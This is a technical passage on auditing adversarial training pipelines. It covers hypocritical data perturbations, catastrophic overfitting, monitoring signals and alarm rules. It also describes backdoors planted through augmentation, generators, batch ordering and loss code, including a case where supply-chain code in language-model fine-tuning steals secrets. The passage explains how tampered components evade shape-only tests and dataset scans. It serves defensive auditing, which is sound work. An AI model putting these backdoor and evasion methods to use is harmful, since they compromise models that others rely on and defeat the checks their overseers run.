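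The fourth theorem holds for any data. Suppose the attacker has changed an image $x$ by a perturbation $p$ no larger than $\epsilon$. Every point within $\epsilon$ of the original image lies within $2\epsilon$ of the altered one, so the larger search covers the whole region that matters:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le 2\epsilon} L(\theta, x+p+\delta, y) \;\ge\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

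If training achieves a low worst-case loss at $2\epsilon$ on the altered images, the worst-case loss at $\epsilon$ on the originals is at least as low. The theorem does not guarantee that training will achieve this, and it assumes that the attacker changed each image by at most $\epsilon$. By the same reasoning, if the stored images were changed by up to $a$, the defender needs a training budget of $\epsilon + a$, and may not know $a$.

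In practice, less than double the usual training budget was enough. PGD training on the altered CIFAR-10 images worked best with a budget of 14/255, reaching 48.63% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual 8/255, slightly above the 46.99% from training on unaltered data with the usual budget. Clean accuracy was 80.00%, about two points below the model trained on unaltered data and eight below the damaged model. The larger budget therefore removes both the misleading rise in clean accuracy and the hidden weakness. Data augmentation at the usual budget helped much less. Gaussian smoothing, the best of the four techniques tried, reached 40.07% under AutoAttack.

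The paper also acknowledges that finding a suitable budget takes several adversarial training runs, that training with large budgets can be difficult, and that choosing among the runs requires test images the attacker has not altered.

A larger budget offers no such protection against a tampered component, because the fourth theorem assumes that the component finds the maximum. In the linear example, doubling the budget makes matters worse, because the reversed perturbation can then raise the margin to 0.55 instead of 0.375. The mixed perturbation would need a budget of 0.7 to do as much damage as the true worst case does at the original budget of 0.1. A tampered component could also ignore the new budget.

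### When only some of the data is altered

The researchers think an attacker could realistically alter every training image, for example when an organisation releases a dataset and wants to stop competitors from training robust models on it. They also repeated the experiment with different shares of clean images, keeping the training budget at 8/255.

| Share of images altered | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy when training on the clean part alone |
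|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.07% | 37.61% | – |
| 90% | 87.49% | 41.51% | 30.65% |
| 80% | 88.30% | 43.66% | 37.99% |
| 60% | 86.46% | 46.98% | 44.95% |
| 40% | 85.29% | 49.20% | 47.17% |
| 20% | 82.72% | 50.56% | 49.78% |
| 0% | 82.17% | 50.63% | 50.63% |

The harm shrinks quickly as the share of clean data grows. With 20% of the images altered, robust accuracy was almost the same as with none. With 40% altered, it fell by 1.43 points. The last column shows that deleting the altered images would have lowered robust accuracy further, because the network still learned something useful from them. Replacing them with clean copies, if copies exist, is better.

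This gives an attacker a reason to target the adversary component rather than the training data. An attacker who controls a fifth of the images can do little harm with this method, but controlling the component lets them affect every image in every batch.

### Later work on altered data

Testing a model on held-out images from the same altered source can give false reassurance. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, applied hypocritical perturbations of increasing size to CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They altered both the training and test images to imitate a fully poisoned source. Larger perturbations lowered robust test accuracy, but they also narrowed the gap between robust performance on the training data and on new data from the altered source. A narrow gap normally suggests that a model has learned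 something general, but here it meant that the new images contained the same misleading patterns.

Two more recent papers come from research on unlearnable examples, which are images altered so that models trained on them perform poorly. Such changes might protect photographs from unwanted collection. Adversarial training has long been a standard countermeasure. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports only 74.5% test accuracy after PGD-based adversarial training on its altered images, 21.5% lower than after training on the originals. That implies a baseline of about 95%, which is more typical of ordinary training, so adversarial training itself probably accounts for part of the drop.

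*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao et al., 2026) gives a fuller comparison on CIFAR-10. Its method changes each image by up to 8/255 so that a network's internal representations of images in the same class become very similar. With an adversarial training budget of 8/255, networks trained on the altered images reached 70.56% clean accuracy, compared with 85.10% for unaltered data. Most older methods lowered accuracy by less than three points at that budget. With smaller training budgets, clean accuracy after training on the altered images fell further, to 45.55% at 6/255 and 31.79% at 4/255.

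These results fit the argument for a larger training budget, since the damage grew as the budget shrank below the size of the stored change. They also show that matching the two budgets no longer protects clean accuracy as well as it once did. But the attacks in both papers aim to reduce clean accuracy, which an auditor would notice in the usual checks. The older 2022 attack is still the closer parallel to hidden tampering, because it raises clean accuracy.

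### What to log besides the norm

The most useful addition is a measure of direction. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed one called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. For an original image $x$ and a perturbed image $x'$, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at $x'$. Then

$$c = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)\cdot g$$

The first term is the largest score that any allowed perturbation could achieve along the gradient, and the second is the score of the actual perturbation. A FOSC of zero means that, judging by the gradient, no allowed perturbation would do better. In the linear example, the three perturbations have identical norms, but FOSC is 0 for the true worst case, 0.068 for the mixed perturbation and 0.143 for the reversed one.

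FOSC also predicted robustness in untampered training better than the loss did. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 using 20-step PGD with step sizes between $\epsilon/8$ and $\epsilon$. The most robust models used steps of $\epsilon/2$ or $\epsilon/4$, and their FOSC values in the last epoch clustered more tightly around zero. The loss distributions were almost the same for all step sizes.

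A low FOSC value has an innocent-looking failure of its own. The measure also approaches zero when the gradient does, and this can happen when a hypocritical perturbation has made the model very confident in the right answer. Dividing the second term by the first avoids much of this problem:

$$r = \frac{(x'-x)\cdot g}{\epsilon\,\|g\|_1}$$

This ratio is 1 for the true worst case in the linear example, about 0.14 for the mixed perturbation and −1 for the reversed one. The ratio is undefined when the gradient is exactly zero, and the log should record those cases separately. Deep networks will give less clear-cut values even when nothing is wrong, because the gradient changes along the path and pixels that are already black or white can move in only one direction. An auditor needs typical values from a trusted run of the same method before setting a threshold.

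The stage of training matters too. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that replacing PGD with the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved the final robustness of their network. Weak perturbations are therefore more worrying near the end of a run than early on, when they may be deliberate.

For each batch it checks, the pipeline should log:

- the largest and the average change as fractions of the pixel range, measured from the augmented image and also from a trusted copy of the original after the same crop and flip;
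- the ratio $r$ for each image, including how many images have a negative value, since a batch average can hide a minority of reversed perturbations;
- the loss on each image before and after the perturbation;
- for a small sample, the images before and after, the labels and the model's weights, so that someone can repeat the calculation later.

Code outside the component has to compute the gradient and the losses, using labels taken directly from the data loader. This takes about one extra forward and backward pass for each batch checked, so most pipelines will check only a sample. They should choose each batch at random after the component has returned its output, so that tampered code cannot return proper perturbations only for the batches that will be checked. A comparison with a separate reference attack is also necessary, because even a ratio near 1 describes only the slope at the point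 the search reached, and a perturbation with a much higher loss may exist elsewhere within the budget.

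## Watching the training loss

The loss that a pipeline logs during adversarial training can be low for two opposite reasons: the model has become robust, or the adversary component has become weak. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains how this happens in one-step training. When FGSM stands in for the inner maximisation, a flexible enough model can minimise the loss by becoming robust, so that no allowed perturbation does much harm. It can also minimise the loss by changing in a way that makes FGSM choose harmless perturbations. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) writes this undesirable outcome as

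$$L(\theta^*, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(\theta^*, x', y)$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the trained weights, $x_{\text{FGSM}}$ for the image that FGSM returns and $D$ for the distance between two images. The training log contains only the left-hand side. To estimate the right-hand side, an auditor needs a stronger attack than the one used in training.

In the linear example, faulty code weakened the perturbations. They can also weaken when the code is correct, because the component computes them from the model's gradients and the model keeps changing.

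### Catastrophic overfitting as a natural experiment

Catastrophic overfitting is the clearest case of an adversary component that stops working in the middle of a run, and it shows an auditor what such a failure looks like in the logs. It happens by accident, when nobody has altered the data and the component runs FGSM correctly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named it, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that it is sudden, unlike the gradual overfitting that Rice and colleagues measured.

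Pan recorded such a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images, measured once per epoch, fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network remained robust to FGSM. Pan then retrained the network, saving both the current weights and their running average every 100 batches, or about four times per epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

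| Measurement | Last sound reading | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| PGD-10 accuracy, current weights | 44% | 11% |
| PGD-10 accuracy, averaged weights | 44–46% | 44–46% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Someone watching only clean accuracy would have thought the run was going well. The averaged weights stayed robust because they follow the current ones slowly. This also helps explain why plain FGSM training kept some robustness in the benchmark by Pan and Yao, who tested averaged weights from the best checkpoint. An auditor should log both sets of weights, since the average can look robust for many epochs after the current weights have lost their robustness.

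Pan also measured how much the training loss changes between robust and collapsed weights. For 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The loss changed by at most 7.5% along every path, even though the network lost 69 to 77% of its PGD-10 accuracy on the paths from after the collapse.

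That 7.5% change is larger than it sounds. Pan followed the benchmark's settings, which include strong label smoothing. This trains the model towards less than full confidence in the correct class. With the usual form of smoothing at this strength, even ideal outputs have a loss of about 1.44, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.30. If Pan measured the smoothed loss, the 7.5% change covers between an eighth and a fifth of the range between these values. A pipeline that uses label smoothing should also log the unsmoothed loss, because small changes are easier to notice in it.

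### Gradient masking

FGSM stops working in these runs because of gradient masking, in which the gradient at an image no longer points towards the perturbations that would fool the model, although they still exist. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), the loss surface becomes sharply curved near the training images, so a single long step along the initial slope misses them. Early in FGSM training, FGSM and PGD perturbations raised the loss by similar amounts. Once masking began, the average loss was much higher on PGD perturbations than on FGSM ones. In PGD training, the difference stayed small throughout.

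The curvature can make a small FGSM step more harmful than a large one. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that this happens after the collapse because a new decision boundary has formed along the direction of the attack. Teymourian and colleagues saw the same pattern when they attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high at 6/255. The network had learned to give the right answer at about the distance where FGSM had placed its training images, but not between there and the original image. An auditor can check for this with little compute by running FGSM at several step sizes, since a sound model's accuracy should fall steadily as the step grows.

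*Ensemble Adversarial Training* adds evidence that the attack gets weaker rather than the model getting better. One-step attacks on models trained this way produced images that even undefended models could easily classify.

An attack with only a few steps can fail in the same way. Pan also tested the collapsing network with PGD-3, which took three steps of 2/255. Accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. PGD-3 may have failed partly because its three steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from where the search starts. Pan attributes the result to gradient masking and concludes that weak iterative attacks are unreliable tests for this kind of collapse.

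### Why training does not undo the damage

Pan argues that training exerts almost no force to bring the weights back. Call a direction $v$ in the space of weights "blind" if moving along it barely changes the training loss but destroys robustness. With learning rate $\eta$, the expected movement along $v$ in one update is

$$-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L\cdot v$$

If the loss is flat along $v$, this is close to zero. The optimiser then does not favour the robust weights over the collapsed ones, and random differences between batches can move the model from one to the other. Pan gives the example of changing the last layer so that the model becomes more confident without altering any of its decisions. The gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially as confidence grows, so the training signal weakens and attacks with few steps stall.

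The flat paths support the claim that nothing pulls the weights back, but they don't explain well why the weights drift away. Pan acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the averaged weights too. One possible source of the bias is that each weight update treats the perturbation as fixed. Pan's measurement recomputed the perturbation at every point, so an update could lower the loss on the perturbation it was given even where the recomputed loss is flat.

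The bias also limits Pan's remedy, which is to reset the weights to their average when validation PGD-10 accuracy drops. With a one-step method that Pan designed for this purpose, two of four runs collapsed without the resets and none of four collapsed with them. Because the sample is so small, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate with resets could still be as high as 53%. For plain FGSM training, the resets did no better than ordinary checkpoint selection.

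If a tampered adversary component returns only weak perturbations, the training loss contains no information about strong ones. Training therefore cannot correct the model's vulnerability to strong perturbations, and no theory of drift is needed to explain why it persists.

### How far the collapse resembles a backdoor

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor. In one test, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM-RS, a version of FGSM that starts from a random point. The budget was 16/255, twice the usual size, for both training and testing.

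| FGSM-RS checkpoint | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best PGD-10 accuracy | 54.69% | 34.31% | 26.01% | 12.63% |
| End of training | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

All three of their FGSM-RS runs collapsed. Anyone choosing between the two checkpoints by clean accuracy or by accuracy on the training attack would have picked the one with no robustness.

Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations come to act as backdoor triggers because they contain a pattern, shared by all images of a class, that the model uses to predict the correct label. To test this, they added a loss term that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class. With this term, the collapse did not occur, and PGD-10 accuracy at the end of training was 33.99%. One epoch of fine-tuning on clean images, a standard treatment for backdoors, also brought collapsed models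 back to stable training, although the collapse tended to return.

These results support the idea that the two failures work similarly inside the network, but the extra loss term may have helped for another reason, such as making the perturbations more varied. Researchers also disagree about whether the collapse is located in a separate part of the network, as a backdoor might be. The earlier paper *Catastrophic Overfitting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traced it to a few channels, the separate feature maps within a layer. Switching those channels off restored much of the accuracy on adversarial images made for the unmodified network. Pan found a more diffuse change. Restoring the groups of weights that had changed most raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

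A collapse poses a different security risk from a backdoor. A backdoor's trigger is usually a secret pattern that produces the answer its attacker wants, whereas an FGSM perturbation depends on the image and the current weights, and after a collapse it leads to the correct answer. Other perturbations still fool the model, and anyone with a PGD implementation can find them. The 2026 paper concludes that the collapse is closer to a weak form of unlearnable data than to a standard backdoor. An auditor who suspects a collapse should run a stronger attack, because a search for triggers would probably find nothing.

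### Causing a collapse on purpose

In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) deliberately caused the collapse to study it. They left the adversary component intact and altered the data, adding a faint, class-specific pattern to every image. They then trained with FGSM at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, where training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images does not collapse.

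The result depended on how strong the pattern was relative to the budget. When it was much weaker, the network did not use it. When it was much stronger, the network could classify the altered images robustly from the pattern alone. When the two were about equal, robust accuracy fell to zero. In one run, this collapse happened around epoch 8, and the network then relied only on the added patterns. A network trained with PGD on the same images used both the patterns and the original content, and it stayed robust.

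Zhao and colleagues (2024) changed the loss instead. At a training budget of 8/255, where their one-step method was otherwise stable, they added a term that enlarged the difference between clean and perturbed images in selected channels of one layer. Targeting 10% of the channels caused a collapse, while 1% was not enough and at 20% the model failed to train at all. In a real pipeline, an attacker would do this by tampering with the loss code, and inspecting the adversary component would not reveal it.

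The training method affects how suspicious a collapse is. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues note that catastrophic overfitting does not occur in PGD training with enough steps, so a collapse in a pipeline meant to run PGD-10 needs an explanation. In one-step training, a collapse is weak evidence of tampering. Pan found 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the published training curves of Pan and Yao's benchmark alone. An attacker could exploit this by switching a pipeline from PGD to plain FGSM and letting catastrophic overfitting occur, so an auditor should check that the pipeline is using the method the team chose.

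### Signals that gave a warning

Pan's most useful early signal was the cosine between the training attack's direction and the direction found by PGD. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Measured every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and PGD-10 accuracy dropped only after that. An epoch in this setup has about 383 batches, so one reading per epoch can miss the whole decline.

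Other warning signs did less well. Statistical signs computed once per epoch, such as rising variance, appeared before only 3 of the 11 collapses in the benchmark. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was no better, because gaps of 15 percentage points also occurred in sound runs. Pan also found that images with small margins tended to fail first, but monitoring them separately gave no earlier warning.

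Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign, a cosine that takes less computation. It compares the gradient that the attack used with the gradient at the finished adversarial image, both of which one-step training already computes. In their example, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. It is less suitable for detecting tampering, because the first gradient comes from the adversary component, and altered code there could supply a false one. Code outside the component would have to recompute that gradient, which would remove most of the saving in computation.

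Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, found that the size of the input gradient rises as the collapse begins. They also link the collapse to gradients concentrated in few pixels, which they measure with

$$PR_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the image. This ratio is 1 if a single input value carries the whole gradient and equals the number of input values if all contribute equally. It is cheap to log, but its normal range depends on the model and dataset.

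Held-out PGD-10 accuracy detects most collapses once they have started. Over 600 epochs of normal training with Pan's method, it never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value so far. In the first abnormal epoch of every collapse Pan observed, it was at least 9.6 points below its best. Pan therefore set the alarm at 8 points. In one run, a reset at this threshold led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the threshold at 10 points, the reset came an epoch later, when the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

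Held-out PGD-10 also missed two collapses:

| Collapsed model | Validation PGD-10 | Cosine | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by PGD-10, caught by the cosine | 43.2% | 0.055 | AutoAttack: 7.5% |
| Missed by both | 59.2% | 0.854 | PGD-50 on test images: 25.6% |

According to Pan, both signals missed one model because it had memorised the validation distribution. Such memorisation is surprising for images kept out of training, so an auditor who saw this result should check whether validation images had leaked into the training set. The model's 92.6% clean accuracy on the test images was also suspicious, because sound runs of the same method reached about 80%.

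### Who controls the held-out test

A strong PGD attack on held-out images is enough to settle most cases, but the other signals are still needed if the attacker can edit a PGD function that training and validation share.

Adding random noise to the test inputs can raise a collapsed model's measured accuracy, even if the attack stays the same. In a 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues report that a collapsed FGSM-RS model, trained and tested at 16/255, had 0.16% accuracy under PGD-50 and 0.00% under AutoAttack. When they added random noise of up to 16/255 to its inputs during evaluation, its accuracy rose to 46.55% and 26.89%, respectively. The best stably trained model in their comparison reached 27.37% under AutoAttack with the same noise.

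They propose the noise openly as a defence and argue that it makes collapsed models useful. An attacker who knows about the noise could average the gradient over many random draws, so these scores may overstate the protection. Someone with access to the evaluation code could also add the same noise secretly, and a model with no robustness of its own would then score about as well as a robust one. The final result therefore has to come from an independent evaluation.

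### A logging schedule and alarm rules

Frequent checks during training have precedents. *Fast is better than free* used a five-step PGD attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training if the attack revealed a collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) checked a random validation batch every 20 batches and temporarily switched to PGD training when it found a collapse. These checks were designed to catch accidental failures. Checks meant to catch tampering must also run code from outside the pipeline and use batches that can't be predicted.

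| When | What to log |
|---|---|
| Every batch | Loss with and without label smoothing; accuracy on the component's own examples |
| Every 50 batches on average, at random | Cosine between the component's perturbation and a trusted PGD-10 perturbation; the loss under each |
| Every epoch | Clean and PGD-10 accuracy on at least 1,000 held-out images, for the current and the averaged weights; FGSM accuracy at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 |
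| Before choosing a checkpoint | AutoAttack on test images that the pipeline has never used |

A PGD-10 comparison every 50 batches takes little extra compute. One-step training needs about 100 forward-and-backward passes for 50 batches, so the comparison's ten passes add about 10%. They add about 2% to PGD-10 training.

The pipeline should raise an alarm in any of these cases:

- **Falling cosine.** The average of the last three readings is below 0.5. This is a suggested starting value, chosen between the 0.8 or so that Pan measured in sound training and the 0.32 just before accuracy fell.
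- **Falling robust accuracy.** Held-out PGD-10 accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far.
- **Unexplained improvement.** Clean accuracy, or accuracy on the component's own examples, jumps by more than 5 points in an epoch while held-out PGD-10 accuracy stays level or falls. The 5 points are also a suggestion.
- **Reversed step sizes.** FGSM does more harm at 2/255 than at 8/255.
- **Difference from a trusted run.** The cosine or PGD-10 accuracy is well below its value at the same stage of an earlier run with verified code.
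- **Missing readings.** A scheduled measurement is absent from the log.

The comparison with a trusted run matters most for detecting tampering. A component that has been weak since the first batch produces no sudden drop, so rules based on a sudden change would miss it. The thresholds above come from small image models, so a team should adjust them using several sound runs of its own method.

The measurement itself can cause false alarms. Averaged weights score at chance level if the network still uses outdated normalisation statistics, so Pan recalculated these statistics on 4,096 training images before each test. Pan also found that adding measurements during training changed which runs collapsed, because they drew from the same random number generator as training. The checks should therefore have their own generator.

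When an alarm goes off, the pipeline should pause and save the weights, the current batch, the component's output and the random number generator's state before anyone resets the model. The auditor can then run a trusted copy of the documented attack from the saved state. If its perturbations match the component's, the component worked correctly on that batch, and the cause is more likely to be an accident, altered data or altered loss code. If they differ by more than rounding error, the component has a bug or someone has changed it.

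## Looking for hidden triggers planted by augmentation or loss code

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of the stored training images and giving those images the label they want. A careful scan of the dataset may find these images. Augmentation or loss code can plant a backdoor without changing the stored images, so even a perfect scan of the dataset would miss it. Augmentation code already changes images after the data loader reads them, and loss code receives the images, the labels and the model. Either can add a trigger to images in memory, let the model train on them and then discard them.

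*Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) explains that nobody reviews these temporary changes because keeping the augmented images would mean storing a new copy of the dataset for every epoch. Uncompressed, each copy of CIFAR-10 takes only about 150 megabytes. Each copy of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs, takes about 193 gigabytes at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, or more than 17 terabytes over a 90-epoch run. A random sample of batches is small enough to store for either dataset.

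### An ordinary transformation as the trigger

In *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022), Rance, Zhao and colleagues built three kinds of backdoor into augmentation code. The attacker controls the augmentation routine but cannot see the model, and the stored dataset is clean.

In the first kind, the code picks images at random, applies an ordinary transformation such as a rotation, and changes their labels to class 0. It can change the labels because augmentation code often wraps the whole dataset object. The model learns its normal task from the other images but also learns to assign rotated images to class 0, so the attacker can trigger the backdoor just by rotating an image.

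| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 94.43% | 10.08% |
| Rotation by 45° | 94.66% | 100.00% |
| Gaussian blur | 94.37% | 100.00% |
| Inverted colours | 94.05% | 98.96% |
| Vertical flip | 92.46% | 98.73% |
| CutMix with an image of class 0 | 94.43% | 99.34% |

Trigger success is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. With ten classes, chance level is 10%. CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Only the vertical flip lowered clean accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

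Adversarial training would not correct the false labels. The adversary component would search for perturbations that move the rotated image away from class 0, and the model would learn to resist them. In principle, this could make the backdoor more reliable, but Rance and colleagues did not test whether it does.

An auditor can look for this kind of backdoor in the finished model by applying each transformation in the augmentation library to held-out images and counting how many the model assigns to each class. A model without the backdoor may misclassify many rotated images, but it should not put nearly all of them in one class.

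### A generator that carries the trigger

The second kind of backdoor is in the generator, a network that some pipelines use to produce extra training images. The generator takes a real image and some random numbers and normally returns another image of the same class. Rance and colleagues trained one that, when given a handwritten 1, sometimes returned a 0 with a trigger pattern. The code left the label as 1, so the classifier learned to classify a 0 with the trigger as a 1.

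The backdoor worked best when the generator did this for half of the 1s. Trigger success was 99.65%, but clean accuracy on the digits was 83.30%, compared with 99.25% for the baseline. Clean accuracy was even lower at other proportions. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, it fell from 84.14% to between 26% and 53%. The baseline seems to come from a classifier trained without any generator, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to generated images in general. Either way, a team would probably reject such a model for its poor accuracy.

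More recent generators have largely removed this weakness. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a trigger to the images of one class in the training data of a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. The model then reproduced the trigger whenever someone asked it for that class. The generated images match their labels, unlike the 0s labelled as 1s.

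They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated images. With a trigger called SIG, a pattern of regular stripes, trigger success reached 99.61%. Clean accuracy was 94.20%, compared with 94.53% for a clean generator and 93.8% without generated images. A team that had been training without generated images would therefore see its accuracy improve after adopting the tampered generator.

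The generator lost some of the detail in finer triggers. The success rate of one such trigger, Narcissus, fell from 98.79% when it was in the real training images to 63.29% when it was in generated images. The attack was also weaker on Stable Diffusion, a widely used public model. Simple fine-tuning on images with a fine trigger gave only 2.5% success, and a method designed for the purpose raised this to 46.5%. Fine-tuning takes about an hour, so an attacker could make many attempts.

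Lu and colleagues say the tampered generator's images are close in quality to a clean generator's. But the inception score, one of their two quality measures, rose from 10.03 to 16.01 with the striped trigger on CIFAR-10. It barely changed on their second dataset, so an unusual score is a reason to look at the images, but a normal score is only weak evidence that they are clean. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that earlier attacks that leave labels intact work much less well when applied directly to generated images, and that defences designed for generated data are still needed.

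### Clean images that imitate a poisoned batch

The third kind of backdoor needs no false labels and no visible trigger in training. It works because the optimiser uses only the average gradient of the batch. Suppose a model has two weights, and a poisoned image would give the gradient (1, 1). Two clean images with gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same average, so training on them moves the weights exactly as the poisoned image would. A real network has millions of weights, so an attacker can at best match the poisoned gradient approximately.

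The idea comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*. Their attacker controls only which images go into each batch, leaving the images and labels unchanged. They trained a network normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. Then they computed the gradient of a poisoned batch, drew 300 random batches of clean images and trained on the one whose gradient was closest to that of the poisoned batch.

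With access to the model, the method achieved 91% trigger success on average, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poisoning. Without access, it used gradients from a substitute model trained on the same batches, and the best average was 68%. In both cases, success varied widely with the target class. Another trigger, made of nine white lines, reached only 34% with access and 18% without, so success also depends heavily on the trigger.

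The order of the data can also spoil a model without any trigger. For an epoch of $N$ batches with learning rate $\eta$, the final weights are approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on which batches came earlier. Shumailov and colleagues sorted the data by the substitute model's loss. Reordering whole batches cut CIFAR-10 test accuracy from about 90% to just under 80%, and regrouping the individual images cut it to 31% or less.

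The code that does this could be outside the training repository, in the operating system's file handling, the storage service or the software that fetches batches in advance. For a large model, different teams or suppliers may control these parts.

Rance and colleagues applied gradient imitation to AugMix, an augmentation method that passes an image through several chains of simple transformations and blends the results with random weights. Their code adjusted the blending weights over 200 optimisation steps until the batch's gradient resembled a poisoned one, rather than choosing among clean batches. Every resulting image was one that ordinary AugMix could have produced.

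After ten clean epochs and ten manipulated batches of 128 images, trigger success was 95.77%. Clean accuracy was 79.10%, 4.73 points below the baseline. With batches of 32, trigger success fell to 84.73%, probably because a smaller batch has fewer blending weights to adjust. The substitute model had the same architecture as the real one, and an attacker who had to guess the architecture might do worse.

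Adversarial training would make gradient imitation harder, because the adversary component changes the images after augmentation. The optimiser would receive a different gradient from the one the attacker matched. To compensate, the attacker's code would also have to simulate the adversary component, which would take far more computation.

### A second task in the loss code

Loss code runs after augmentation, so a saved copy of every augmented batch would not contain a trigger that the loss code adds. The blind attacker in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* knows the task, the general kind of data and the likely architectures, but not settings such as the learning rate.

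The attacker's code adds a trigger to copies of the current images and computes a second loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's answer on those copies. It then returns a weighted sum of the normal loss and the second one. Badly chosen weights would leave the model unable to learn one of the two tasks, and the right ones depend on data the attacker cannot see. The code therefore calculates them during training, using a standard method for learning several tasks at once. If $g_m$ is the gradient of the normal loss and $g_b$ that of the backdoor loss, it solves

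$$\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\;\big\|\alpha\, g_m + (1-\alpha)\, g_b\big\|_2^2$$

For example, if $g_m = (2, 0)$ and $g_b = (0, 1)$, the solution is $\alpha = 0.2$ and the combined gradient is (0.4, 0.8). A small step against that gradient lowers both losses. In a test on two-digit numbers with two backdoors, accuracy on the normal task was 96.04% with this method and 94.48% with fixed equal weights. A model without any backdoor reached 95.76%.

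On ImageNet, a network trained from scratch had 65.3% clean accuracy with or without the backdoor, and a nine-pixel trigger worked 99% of the time. In a fine-tuned network, a single-pixel trigger also worked 99% of the time, and the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. A trigger can also be something that already appears in unaltered inputs. A model that classified film reviews learned to rate any review that mentioned a certain director as positive, and it kept its normal accuracy on other reviews.

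Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also looked at the tests in the three most popular PyTorch repositories of the time: fairseq, transformers and fast.ai. The tests checked only the dimensions of the loss, not its value. A weighted sum of two losses has the same dimensions as one loss, so the altered code would pass. The researchers point out that values are hard to test because results on graphics processors vary with hardware and randomness.

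A team can still write a useful test by fixing the weights and the batch and checking that the loss is within a small tolerance of its known value. The test should include a nearly trained model, because the malicious code can stay inactive until the loss is low. These findings are about five years old, and the repositories may have better tests now.

### When the reported loss is correct

A test of the loss value would catch the code in that study but miss a newer attack. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tampered with the model code that organisations download with a language model's weights. While a victim fine-tuned the model on private data, the code looked for secrets such as passwords for online services and trained the model to repeat them in response to a special query. In the main experiments,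 the attackers recovered more than 98% of the secrets.

The code changed the gradient without directly changing the reported loss. The loss curve stayed close to a clean run's but did not match it exactly, because the hidden updates gradually changed the model. Training took 13.8% longer and used 0.55% more graphics memory.

Li and colleagues suggest monitoring the size of each layer's updates and the graph of operations used to compute gradients. Update sizes may reveal this attack because it concentrates its hidden training in the later layers. A more direct check is to save the weights and one batch, recompute the gradient with trusted model and loss code, and compare it with the gradient that reached the optimiser. This would catch both attacks on the batches where they were active, if the checking code shares nothing with the suspect code.

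### Backdoors in adversarially trained models

The experiments described so far used ordinary training or fine-tuning, so they do not show whether these backdoors would survive adversarial training. Tests with poisoned data give some indication, but their results conflict.

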